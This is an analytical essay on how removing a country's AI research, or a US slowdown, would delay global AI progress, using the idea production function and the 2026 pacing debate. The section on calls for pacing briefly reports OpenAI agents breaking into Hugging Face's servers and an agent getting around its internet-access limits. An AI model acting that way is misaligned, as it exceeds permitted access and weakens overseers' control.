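The finding that applies best to AI is the importance of access to the very best research. AI researchers also build on a small number of influential papers, so losing access to those papers could do a lot of damage. Published papers now reach other countries in seconds, so the obstacle today would be secrecy. But an AI developer can often learn something from a rival's model through distillation, whereas a biochemist in 1917 had no substitute for a missing German journal.

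The results on doctoral students probably apply to AI too. If American universities lost many of their AI professors, the effect on new researchers would build up over ten or twenty years. However, researchers now get much of their training in frontier AI at companies, because companies have the largest computers. Even a university that kept all its professors could be unable to teach students how to train a frontier model.

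Waldinger's finding that local colleagues don't matter is the least safe to apply to AI. He argued in his draft that cheaper communication has made nearby colleagues even less important than they were in the 1930s. That is reasonable for open science, where a physicist can discuss a problem with anyone, but employees of a secretive AI company can discuss their most important work only with one another. The leading models are also trained by large teams that share code and computers, so most colleagues are in effect co-authors. Breaking up such a team could do more harm than the German evidence on local colleagues suggests.

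Frontier AI differs from these historical cases most in its dependence on equipment. In *Bombs, Brains, and Science*, Waldinger (2016) compared how Nazi dismissals of scientists and Allied bombing affected university departments. Losing 10% of a department's scientists lowered its output by 0.2 standard deviations, and the damage persisted for decades. Losing 10% of its buildings lowered output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the department recovered. These figures would be misleading for frontier AI because its researchers depend so heavily on chips.

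Scarce compute can also reduce the harm from losing people. If a laboratory's researchers are already waiting for chips, those who stay can use the chips their departing colleagues would have used. AI laboratories then resemble American mathematics in the 1990s, when extra people added little because the number of posts and journal pages was fixed. The comparison does not hold if the best researchers leave, because they decide which experiments are worth running on the chips.

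Companies can also respond to closed borders in ways that scientists in the 1920s could not. Glennon (2024), in *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?*, found that American multinationals hired more people abroad when they couldn't get enough visas for skilled workers, with much of the hiring in Canada, India and China. If AI companies do the same, a visa restriction today would reduce the world's research much less than the 1920s quotas may have, at least when it affects people a large company already wants to hire.

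## A model of how losing a country's research would slow progress

The historical studies compare fields, departments or groups of scientists with one another, so they can't be used to measure the effect on the world's total output. Economists who study long-run growth have an equation for that total. Applied to AI, it implies that losing three quarters of the world's research inputs would at first roughly halve the speed of progress. The speed would later recover, but the world would stay a little over a year behind where it would otherwise have been if the remaining inputs grow as fast as computing power has, or more than seven years behind if they grow 20% a year.

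### The idea production function

The equation is called the idea production function:

dA/dt = θ × S^λ × A^φ

Charles Jones used this form in a 1995 model of economic growth, and Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI. The terms mean the following:

- A is the stock of ideas. For AI, Cunningham and colleagues measure it by how little compute a developer needs to train a model to a given level. If a new method halves the compute, A doubles.
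- dA/dt is the rate at which researchers add to that stock.
- S is the research input, such as the number of researchers or the compute they use.
- λ (lambda) describes what extra input adds. If λ is 0.5, four times the input produces only twice as many new ideas, because teams duplicate one another's work.
- φ (phi) describes how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. When φ is below 1, ideas get harder to find, in the sense that a fixed number of researchers produces a smaller percentage improvement each year.
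- θ (theta) is a constant that sets the overall scale.

Old ideas can help researchers even when φ is below 1. If φ is 0.5 and the stock of ideas grows fourfold, the same number of researchers find twice as many new ideas a year. But the stock's percentage growth halves, because the stock is now four times as large.

Bloom, Jones and colleagues found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that research productivity was falling in every industry, product and group of firms they examined. In their best-known example, doubling the density of computer chips now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, AI developers have made very fast progress so far. The compute needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, fell 700-fold by 2026, or by a factor of about 2.5 a year. But the number of people and chips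 devoted to the problem also grew very quickly.

### What happens when a share of the inputs disappears

Suppose research inputs have long grown at a steady rate n, and a share s of them suddenly disappears while the rest keep growing at rate n. We can derive the resulting delay in five steps.

1. Dividing the equation by A gives the percentage growth of ideas, g = θ × S^λ × A^(φ−1). More input raises g, and a larger stock of ideas lowers it.
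2. Growth is steady when these two effects cancel out. That happens when λ × n = (1 − φ) × g, so the steady rate is g = n × λ/(1 − φ).
3. When the share s disappears, S falls to (1 − s) of its old level. A doesn't fall, because everyone can still use the ideas already published. Growth therefore drops at once to (1 − s)^λ of its former rate.
4. The remaining inputs keep growing, but the stock of ideas now grows more slowly than before, so new ideas don't get harder to find as quickly. Growth gradually returns to its old rate.
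5. The remaining inputs need some time D to grow back to the world's old total. They have to grow by a factor of 1/(1 − s), so e^(nD) = 1/(1 − s), which gives D = ln(1/(1 − s))/n. From then on, the world always has the inputs it would otherwise have had D years earlier. The stock of ideas ends up the same D years behind, because older ideas become an ever smaller part of it.

The lasting delay therefore depends only on the share of research lost and how fast the remaining research grows. λ affects the size of the initial slowdown and how quickly the delay builds up. φ affects how much progress the world makes in a normal year, but not how many years it loses.

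Losing a country's research would cause a one-time delay of fixed length as long as inputs elsewhere kept growing at their old rate. If inputs had stopped growing, the delay would keep getting longer. In that case, with λ at 0.5 and three quarters of the inputs gone, every later advance would take twice as long.

### The delay in years

World AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI. The equation uses continuous growth, so n = ln 3.3 = 1.19. The number of researchers grows much more slowly. An illustrative rate is 20% a year (n = 0.18), close to the growth of about 24% a year in papers accepted at NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025.

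If s is 0.75, the delay approaches ln 4/1.19 = 1.2 years at the compute rate and ln 4/0.18 = 7.6 years at the researcher rate. The table also shows how quickly the delay builds up if λ is 0.5.

| | Three quarters lost, inputs grow 3.3-fold a year | Three quarters lost, inputs grow 20% a year | Half lost, inputs grow 3.3-fold a year | Half lost, inputs grow 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of ideas just after the loss | 50% of normal | 50% of normal | 71% of normal | 71% of normal |
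| Delay after 1 year | 0.4 years | 0.5 years | 0.2 years | 0.3 years |
| Delay after 5 years | 1.1 years | 2.2 years | 0.5 years | 1.2 years |
| Delay after 10 years | 1.2 years | 3.9 years | 0.6 years | 2.1 years |
| Eventual delay | 1.2 years | 7.6 years | 0.6 years | 3.8 years |

In the first year, the growth of the remaining inputs hardly matters. The world would lose about five or six months in either of the three-quarters cases, so an observer could not yet tell a brief setback from a delay that would eventually reach 7.6 years. Even after a decade, only half of that longer delay would have built up.

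Each halving of the inputs adds the same delay, about seven months at the compute rate or 3.8 years at the researcher rate. Losing a country with a small share of the inputs would therefore cause little delay. Britain, for example, had about 4% of the first authors at NeurIPS in 2025. Losing 5% of the world's inputs would delay progress by about two weeks at the compute rate, or a little over three months at the researcher rate.

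Compute growth has slowed since the surge of 2023, when the capacity added each quarter grew roughly sixfold a year. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts the increase in total capacity at 2.6-fold for the most recent year. At that rate, losing three quarters of the world's compute would cause a delay of about 1.5 years instead of 1.2.

### Counting people and compute together

AI research needs both people and chips. A Cobb–Douglas function is a common way to model how they combine. It gives each input a fixed weight, and the weights add up to one. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) uses this form with compute and the number of AI researchers as the inputs.

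An input's share of spending is a rough guide to its weight. A company that minimises its costs will keep spending on an input until another dollar there adds as much as a dollar spent on anything else. Cunningham and colleagues show that, under that assumption, the input's share of spending equals its weight. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models, which leaves up to two thirds for compute.

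With these weights, the combined inputs grow at 2/3 × 1.19 + 1/3 × 0.18 = 0.86. Losing three quarters of both people and chips would then delay progress by 1.6 years.

The United States and Britain don't have the same share of both. They have about three quarters of the compute, but only about two fifths of the first authors at NeurIPS in 2025. Weighting the two losses in the same way gives:

D = (2/3 × ln 4 + 1/3 × ln(1/0.6)) / 0.86 = 1.3 years

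This is a rough figure for the complete and permanent loss of both countries' AI research. Counting first authors is a poor way to measure how many people do secret work at American companies, and the delay would be longer if they make up more of the world's effective research staff than the count suggests. But 20% may be too low a growth rate for the number of researchers at the frontier, and faster growth would shorten the delay. Cunningham and colleagues report that the staff of leading AI companies has grown two- to threefold a year, though some of the new staff already worked on AI elsewhere and some aren't researchers.

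### When the assumptions fail

The formula assumes that inputs elsewhere keep growing as before, but they might not, because American companies buy most of the chips and so pay for much of the work on better ones. If compute outside the two countries only doubled each year for five years before returning to 3.3-fold annual growth, the eventual delay from losing three quarters of the world's compute would rise from 1.2 to 3.3 years. If the slower growth were permanent, progress would settle at 58% of its old speed, and the world would fall another five months behind its old path every year.

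Slower progress could reduce investment. In one of Cunningham and colleagues' models, better AI raises revenue, and companies spend the revenue on more compute. If losing a leading country's research made AI products improve more slowly, it would weaken this loop everywhere. However, investors currently fund much of the laboratories' spending, so the effect would depend on what investors expected from the remaining developers. Governments might also spend more if they saw a chance to take the lead.

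The formula also assumes that everyone draws on one stock of ideas. If two groups of countries, one with three quarters of the inputs and the other with a quarter, stopped sharing results, each would advance using only its own inputs. The smaller group would be slowed as much as if the larger one had closed its laboratories, so its delay would approach 14 months at the compute rate. The larger group's delay would be ln(1/0.75)/1.19, or about three months. At the researcher rate, the delays would be 7.6 years for the smaller group and 1.6 years for the larger.

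China's lag gives a rough check on how far ideas spread. Epoch AI estimates that the United States has added about 7.2 times as much AI compute as China since 2022. If the two countries shared nothing and compute were the only input, China would eventually trail by ln(7.2)/1.19 years, or about 20 months. Even with 17% of the world's compute, about the most that the smuggling estimates allow, it would trail by about 15 months. The measured lag averaged seven months. Chinese developers therefore seem to benefit a good deal from foreign research, or to make up for having fewer chips with people and more efficient methods.

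Some ideas are useful only to those with enough compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite a finding by Gundlach and colleagues that algorithms improved about 2.5-fold a year for models at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold a year for small ones. In an extreme version of this pattern, better algorithms add nothing until training compute catches up with them. If the largest data centres closed, researchers elsewhere might then know how to build a better model long before they had the chips to train it, and the best available models could stop improving even while researchers kept finding new ideas.

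Relocation would shorten the delay. If half of the lost inputs moved to other countries and were as productive there, the world would lose 37.5% of its inputs instead of 75%. The eventual delay would fall by two thirds, to about five months at the compute rate or 2.6 years at the researcher rate. It would fall by more than half because the first inputs restored, when few remain, shorten the delay most.

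Finally, the equation treats inputs as interchangeable, although losing the best researchers would slow progress more than losing the same number of other researchers. A larger s can account for this, but nobody has a reliable way to choose its value.

### A country that adds researchers

The same equation applies when a country adds to the world's research. If it increases research inputs by a share a, growth first rises to (1 + a)^λ times its old rate and then falls back. Progress eventually ends up ln(1 + a)/n years ahead of where it would have been.

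If a country added 20% to the world's AI researchers when their number was already growing by 20% a year, the world would always have as many researchers as it would otherwise have had a year later, so progress would end up one year ahead. With λ at 0.5, progress would be only about 10% faster at first, so most of that one-year lead would take a long time to build up. At the rate compute grows, adding 20% would bring progress forward by only about eight weeks.

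Doubling the inputs saves as much time as halving them adds. But at the researcher rate, a 75% increase saves only about three years, while a 75% loss causes a delay of 7.6 years. If the world lost three quarters of its researchers, it would have to quadruple the number that remained to return to the original total.

The gain is real only if the researchers are new to the field or do better work after moving. Otherwise, hiring them from another country's laboratories only relocates their work. Where jobs are scarce, even newcomers may add little. Borjas and Doran found that Soviet mathematicians mostly displaced American ones, which corresponds to a very low λ for people when other inputs stay fixed.

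Extra researchers may also take time to have any effect. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) raises the possibility that an increase in AI research effort leads to progress only after a fixed lag of a few years. Students take years to train, but experienced engineers who get access to more chips could have an effect much sooner.

A country whose inputs keep growing faster than everyone else's raises the world's long-run rate of progress, as well as bringing progress forward. If a country has a tenth of the world's inputs and increases them by 50% a year while the rest grow by 20%, the world's inputs grow by 23% at first, but their growth rate approaches 50% as that country comes to dominate. Losing such a country early would look harmless in current statistics, yet it would lower the long-run rate of progress. No country can increase its number of researchers this fast for long,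 because it runs out of people, but it could keep increasing its chips for longer.

### When AI does more of the research

AI systems now do part of the work of AI research. Cunningham and colleagues report that, according to OpenAI, the share of its research compute used by AI for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months. Epoch AI finds that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at public prices, has recently doubled about every month.

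Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what happens if AI can do everything a human researcher does. Better algorithms allow the same chips to run more copies of the AI, so the number of AI researchers grows with both the stock of ideas A and the compute K. If these copies do nearly all the research and can make up for limits on experiments, A × K replaces S in the equation:

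dA/dt = θ × K^λ × A^(φ+λ)

Ideas now also help produce the researchers who find new ideas, so the exponent on A rises from φ to φ + λ. If φ + λ is still below 1, the earlier delay formula holds, with n as the growth rate of compute. Losing three quarters of the world's compute would delay progress by 1.2 years.

If φ + λ is above 1, progress accelerates even when nobody adds any chips, and the formula no longer applies. With compute held constant and λ at 0.5, losing three quarters of that compute doubles the time to every later milestone, so an advance two years away would be four years away. The delay is limited, but the world would miss far more progress in those two extra years than it made in any earlier two years. Cunningham and colleagues also note that small differences in technical skill between developers could turn into large gaps in capability.

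The condition φ + λ > 1 is equivalent to a return to research, λ/(1 − φ), above 1. Estimates are on both sides of that line:

| Source and area | Return to research |
|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, computer chess | 0.83 |
| Erdil and colleagues, computer vision | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Erdil and colleagues, reinforcement learning | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| Erdil and colleagues, solvers for logic problems | 1.28 to 6.90 |
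| Erdil and colleagues, linear programming | 0.25 to 3.10 |
| GATE, AI software | 1.25 |
| Cunningham and colleagues, AI training | about 1 |

The ranges are the 90% intervals from *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), and most are too wide to show whether progress would accelerate. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho regard chess as the area with the best data, and its return is below 1. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI's effect on the economy, takes its return of 1.25 from their work and combines it with a λ of 0.4, which implies a φ of 0.68. Another step of the same calibration uses a λ of 0.14. If the world lost three quarters of its inputs, growth would initially fall to 57% of normal with a λ of 0.4, and to 82% with a λ of 0.14.

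Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, argue that the return is probably above 1, because AI software has improved faster than the research effort behind it has grown. Like Cunningham and colleagues, they divide one growth rate by another. Erdil and colleagues warn that this method probably overstated the return in chess by a good deal. Eth and Davidson also discuss two obstacles to acceleration: the limited compute for experiments and the months each training run takes. They think better algorithms could ease both, since past research has reduced the compute experiments need and shortened training runs.

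AI doesn't yet do all the research, so Cunningham and colleagues also tested whether it already helps enough to accelerate progress. In their data, a 2.7-fold improvement in algorithms raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 6.5 points. With a return to research of 1, acceleration would sustain itself if those 6.5 points also raised research effort 2.7-fold, or about 15% per point. Engineers at Anthropic said in a survey that AI had made them four times as productive, after a gain of 16 points. That is about 9% per point, less than the 15% needed, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated the effect.

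By this test, AI research isn't yet accelerating on its own. But the effect per point has been rising, and in a note published by METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI systems' abilities, two researchers who co-wrote the paper call the calibration "very loose" and can't rule out a substantial acceleration. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes the extra money that AI progress brings in and research in other industries. In its simulation, automating all software research and 5% of research elsewhere leads to explosive growth within six years.

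### Whether compute can replace people

All this assumes that chips running AI can replace researchers. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), to measure how easily one input can replace another. A laboratory can largely make up for missing researchers with more compute if σ is above 1. If σ is below 1, the laboratory needs both, and the scarcer one limits its progress.

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. As compute became cheaper relative to salaries, these companies used much more of it per employee, which gives a σ of 2.58. But larger models make experiments more expensive. When Whitfill and Wu replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company can run near the scale of its largest models, the estimate was −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their theory, but this estimate is statistically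 indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that researchers and experiments are useful only in fixed proportions.

The data are too weak to show which of these results is right. There are only 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training its models. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs in 2024.

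*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a σ of 0.61, so the number of researchers limits research output however much compute there is. The maximum output is L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)), where L is the number of researchers and α is AI's capability, which runs from 0 to 1 and sets how much weight AI has in research compared with people. Unlimited compute could raise output to about six times what the researchers would produce alone when α is 0.5, and to about 370 times when α is 0.9. At any capability below 1, losing 40% of the researchers lowers the maximum by 40%.

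Some work may need people for longer than these smooth formulas imply. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. They cite several researchers who think that agents so far find only the easy improvements, the low-hanging fruit. If that continues, the remaining ideas will need people, and progress will depend on how fast the number of skilled researchers grows.

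For the United States and Britain, giving more weight to compute and less to people has two opposing effects on the delay. The world would lose a larger share of what research needs, because the two countries have a larger share of its compute than of its researchers, but compute elsewhere can grow back much faster. If only people mattered, losing two fifths of them would eventually delay progress by 2.8 years at the growth rate for researchers. If only compute mattered, losing three quarters of it would delay progress by 1.2 years, provided that other countries could still buy enough chips.

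The world could still lose more progress from the shorter delay. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that algorithms improve threefold to tenfold a year. After a delay of 1.2 years, developers would need about 3.6 times as much compute to train the same model if the slower estimate is right, and about 14 times as much if the faster one is.

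## What people expect if the United States slows down

In the growth equation, laboratories elsewhere carry on as before if American research shrinks. Whether they would do so became a practical question in 2026, because the heads of leading American companies called for slower development and one of those companies stopped training its best models. Some people expect a slower United States to slow everyone down. Others expect China to take the lead, research to move abroad, or a closer race to speed everyone up. Much of the disagreement is about how fast Chinese developers could improve with nobody ahead of them.

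### The calls for pacing

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. On 28 July, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Simon Willison reports 1,324 signatures, including those of OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The letter asked the US government to help develop the tools for slowing down later, as Zvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, but it didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

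US companies had already faced some delays. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic suspended two models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to postpone the full release of GPT-5.6. In August, OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic announced that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. In September, OpenAI stopped training its most capable models after an agent got around limits on its internet access, and then shelved its next release. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that such setbacks delay OpenAI by weeks to months.

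Amodei published his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September. According to *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026), he wants independent evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and eventually a global arrangement. He doesn't want companies to stop training models altogether.

Neither the American nor the Chinese government welcomed calls for a slowdown. President Trump replied that "whoever wins AI wins". China's foreign ministry dismissed the calls as "fearmongering", according to Leicht and Singer's *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (2026). Singer thinks China's position could change if its companies see dangerous behaviour in their own models. Some Chinese commentators think American supporters and opponents of a slowdown both want to contain China, according to Sputnik's *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain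 China* (2026), a Russian state-media article based on China's Global Times.

Later in September the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI. Trump and six technology companies also signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, the Associated Press reported. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, recommends using the talks to prepare ways to verify that each side keeps its promises.

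### Slowing American models alone

*America First* points to a tension in the American debate over a slowdown. Opponents warn that China would overtake the United States, but some also claim that Chinese developers progress by copying American models. If they do depend on copying, slower progress in American models would leave them less to copy, and a slowdown in the United States alone could slow AI everywhere, without a treaty.

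The essay's writer calls this speculation, and the evidence is mostly a few social-media posts. In one, a researcher gives a rough guess at how much different factors contributed to Kimi K3. The writer also accepts that Chinese labs have invented techniques that American labs now use.

It proposes measuring how much of each foreign model derives from the public abilities of American models. That would be useful, but even an exact figure wouldn't show what foreign developers could have built without American models. Suppose 40% of a Chinese model's ability came from training on American models' answers. Without those answers, its developer might lose nearly all of that 40%, or might replace most of it by paying experts to write examples.

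The essay also suggests that American companies could release new abilities more slowly while advancing quickly in private. This would protect their lead, because foreign developers would have less to learn from. But it would slow only the public models. The most capable systems would improve as fast as before, which is what worries many of the letter's signatories.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't follow them. It starts from IFP's estimate that the top American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as the top Chinese ones, which should put them 13 months ahead. Using evidence such as DeepSeek's distillation experiments, IFP also estimated that copying American models' answers closes about half of that gap. ChinaTalk's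 writer thinks followers gain slightly more, because they can also wait for training data to become cheaper.

The 13-month figure seems to assume that Chinese developers would have equally good algorithms. A sixteenfold increase in 13 months is about 13-fold a year, which is roughly the 4.1-fold yearly growth in training compute multiplied by a threefold yearly improvement in algorithms. Compute growth alone would take nearly two years to produce the same increase. If Chinese developers also lost access to American methods, they could therefore trail by much more than 13 months.

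American companies have made copying harder since then. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its defences have cut the amount of data that copiers collect by 90–99%. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. But anyone who uses a model to write software can still see much of what it does, such as the files it edits and the tests it runs. A Chinese developer can train its own model on those actions.

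If other countries follow the American frontier, China's lag should grow towards 13 months as these defences take effect. If a Chinese laboratory without access to American models stayed only seven months behind, that would be strong evidence against this view, and setting a new record would be even stronger evidence.

### If China took the lead

Many opponents of a slowdown expect China to benefit. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sides with Trump. David Sacks, formerly Trump's adviser on AI, says the United States is only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts", according to 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips*. Amodei accepts part of the argument, writing in the passage Qian quotes that Chinese projects will pull ahead if democracies slow down by more than their lead.

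These arguments are mainly about who leads, and China could take the lead even if AI progressed much more slowly than before. Suppose China is g months behind. The United States slows to a fraction p of the frontier's old speed, and Chinese developers advance at a fraction c. If c is larger than p, China catches up after g/(c − p) months. With a seven-month gap, the results are:

| American speed | China at full speed | China at three-quarters speed | China at half speed |
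|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 7 months | 9 months | 14 months |
| Half | 14 months | 28 months | never |
| Three quarters | 28 months | never | never |

If Chinese developers kept their full speed, the world would lose seven months of progress no matter how much the United States slowed down. For example, at half speed the United States would stay ahead for 14 months and make seven months' worth of progress in that time. China would then take the lead and restore the old pace. If Chinese developers could manage only half speed on their own, they would take the lead only if the United States went even slower, and world progress would stay at half its old speed.

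Half speed seems plausible from Parrack's figures. He estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much compute as a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The Chinese laboratory would then work at about 53% of American speed. By the same figures, the American laboratory could cut its research compute by nearly three quarters and still match the Chinese laboratory's speed.

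This is one reason Parrack thinks the United States has room to slow down. He also argues that a steadier pace might not delay it much, because rushing leads to failed training runs and forced pauses. But he considers several objections, including that China might pool its compute while American companies kept competing with one another.

The size of the effect also depends on what people mean by slowing down. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that the concrete rules safety advocates ask for would affect the race by perhaps 1–2%. Taking 2% off a tenfold compute advantage would still leave the United States with 9.8 times as much compute as China. A law that capped research spending would reduce the lead much more. These figures are individual writers' estimates, and none comes from a survey or forecasting tournament.

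Qian examines several advantages that people attribute to China and finds that most don't matter at the frontier. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two thirds of it, and power can't replace missing chips. Chinese companies don't have a large advantage in useful training data either, since Chinese makes up only about 1.1% of web content.

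China would also have to want the lead. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, testified to a congressional committee that Chinese policymakers mainly want to use AI throughout the economy and aren't aiming for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work. The heads of Chinese laboratories can be more ambitious. According to Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*, Elon Musk predicted in June that a Chinese model would match Anthropic's Fable in early 2027. Tang Jie, who runs Z.ai, replied that it "won’t take that long". But Fable 5 came out in June 2026, so a Chinese model that matched it in early 2027 would be seven to nine months behind, no less than China's average lag.

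People who expect the pace of AI research to hardly change would be wrong if Chinese developers caught up with a slower United States and then slowed down too.

### If research moved abroad

Researchers can sometimes avoid a rule by working where it doesn't apply. Chinese companies have already done this while staying in China, by renting chips abroad to train their models. Mint cites an IFP estimate that remote access supplied nearly a quarter of China's AI compute, and smuggled chips another fifth.

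An investor in Shanghai told Mint that talent could follow computing power, and that China's best engineers might leave the country if they can't get chips. Access to chips also gives American researchers a reason to stay. Most new AI chips go to the United States, so researchers who left would usually have less compute.

A strict American limit on research compute could change this. If it applied only to data centres in the United States, a company could run its experiments in Canada. American companies already hire more people abroad when they can't get enough visas. But Congress could extend the limit to American companies everywhere and to foreign laboratories that use American chips. In November 2026, the government similarly extended its chip controls to foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies.

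This view would lose support if a binding American limit lasted for several years without an increase in large training runs or senior researchers elsewhere. OpenAI's pauses don't test this view, because a company wouldn't move its laboratory abroad to avoid a few weeks' delay.

### If rivalry sets the pace

AI companies may work so fast partly because they fear one another. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their situation to the prisoner's dilemma. Every company might prefer that all of them slow down, but each does better by continuing, whatever the others do. A narrower gap between the United States and China could make this worse. Situational Awareness' *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024) warns that a tight race would force both countries to develop AI at "breakneck pace".

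On this view, a slowdown in the United States could be short, because American companies would feel more pressure to speed up again as China got closer. The world might therefore lose less progress than the table suggests.

Some evidence suggests that American companies respond to Chinese competition. Liu (2026), in *China’s AI catch-up is forcing Silicon Valley to cut prices*, reports that OpenAI decided to cut the prices of two models by 80% and 20%, and that Anthropic abandoned a planned price increase. But lower prices don't necessarily speed up research. They may attract more customers, or leave the companies with less money for new models.

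The summer of 2026 provides some evidence against the view that competition with China makes American developers hurry. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, described a lull among the leading developers in August, although Chinese models had recently come close to the American ones and the developers had no formal agreement to slow down. The lull was short, however, and safety problems and government checks may have outweighed the competition.

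Competition among American companies may matter more than the gap with China. OpenAI and Anthropic were level in October 2026, so each had a close rival regardless of what Chinese developers did. A company worried about its rivals also can't go much faster without more chips.

A larger lead over China might not lead the United States to slow down either. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would need to be before it could comfortably slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. She concludes that they want as large a lead as possible. If American companies kept increasing their research spending as China fell further behind, that would be evidence against the idea that rivalry with China determines the pace of research.

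### Whether rivals gained during OpenAI's pauses

Chinese developers showed no sign of joining the slowdown. NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month* reports that they released 16 models in one month that autumn. A DeepSeek engineer rejected pacing AI development because he didn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and affordable.

But Chinese developers didn't catch up. In late November the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, according to Tom's Hardware. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its method in a way that slightly hurt Chinese models, but not enough to explain an 18-point gap. If anyone gained from OpenAI's pauses, it was probably Anthropic, which was tied with OpenAI in October and clearly ahead in November. Even that is uncertain, because Anthropic must have started work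 on Fable 5.2 well before its release.

The pauses are weak evidence of what would happen if the whole country slowed down. Only OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, so followers still had new American models to learn from.

Chinese companies soon had problems too, after the new American rule on foreign data centres took effect on 19 November. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.5, due in November, might not appear until the first quarter of 2027 or later. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations said the time between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its foreign compute. Tencent's president also warned that training would slow, according to Mint.

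If China's lag grows in 2027, it will be hard to tell how much is due to the chip shortage and how much to the defences against copying. But Chan told VOA that the two should affect different stages of development. Losing access to American models' answers hurts the later training that refines a model, so it should delay updates first, while losing foreign compute mainly affects the long initial training runs for new flagship models.

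The chip shortage could eventually make China more independent. The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* reports that it may speed up the switch to Chinese-made chips. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that 2027 would be critical in showing whether these chips can sustain long training runs. If they can, a later American slowdown would delay AI progress worldwide less than one in 2026 would have.

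### A fall in investment

The United States could also slow down without anyone deciding to. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) describes what might happen if investors lost faith in AI. American companies would dismiss staff, raise prices and rely more on military contracts. Chinese developers would be better protected because they also get money from the state and concentrate on cheap, practical systems. They could then win customers in poorer countries that American companies had neglected.

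Language models have kept improving since December 2025, when the article argued that they were reaching a plateau and gave this as one reason to expect a crash. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.2, released that month, a score of 152 on its capabilities index, and Fable 5.2 reached 174 eleven months later. Investors could still lose faith if AI companies failed to make a profit, however good their models became.

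Chinese start-ups may also be less protected than this scenario suggests. Mint reports that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax are unprofitable and need to keep releasing new models to raise money. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, according to 80,000 Hours. If investors everywhere turned against AI, Alibaba and Tencent could keep funding it with profits from their other businesses, but the start-ups might run out of money before their American rivals did.

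A crash could slow AI research worldwide more than an American pacing law would. Under such a law, foreign laboratories might spend as before, and American companies could keep buying chips to serve their customers. In a crash, chip orders would fall too, and the remaining laboratories would need longer to replace the lost research. However, if Chinese start-ups kept raising money and improving their models while American companies cut back, that would support Chatham House's view that China is better protected.
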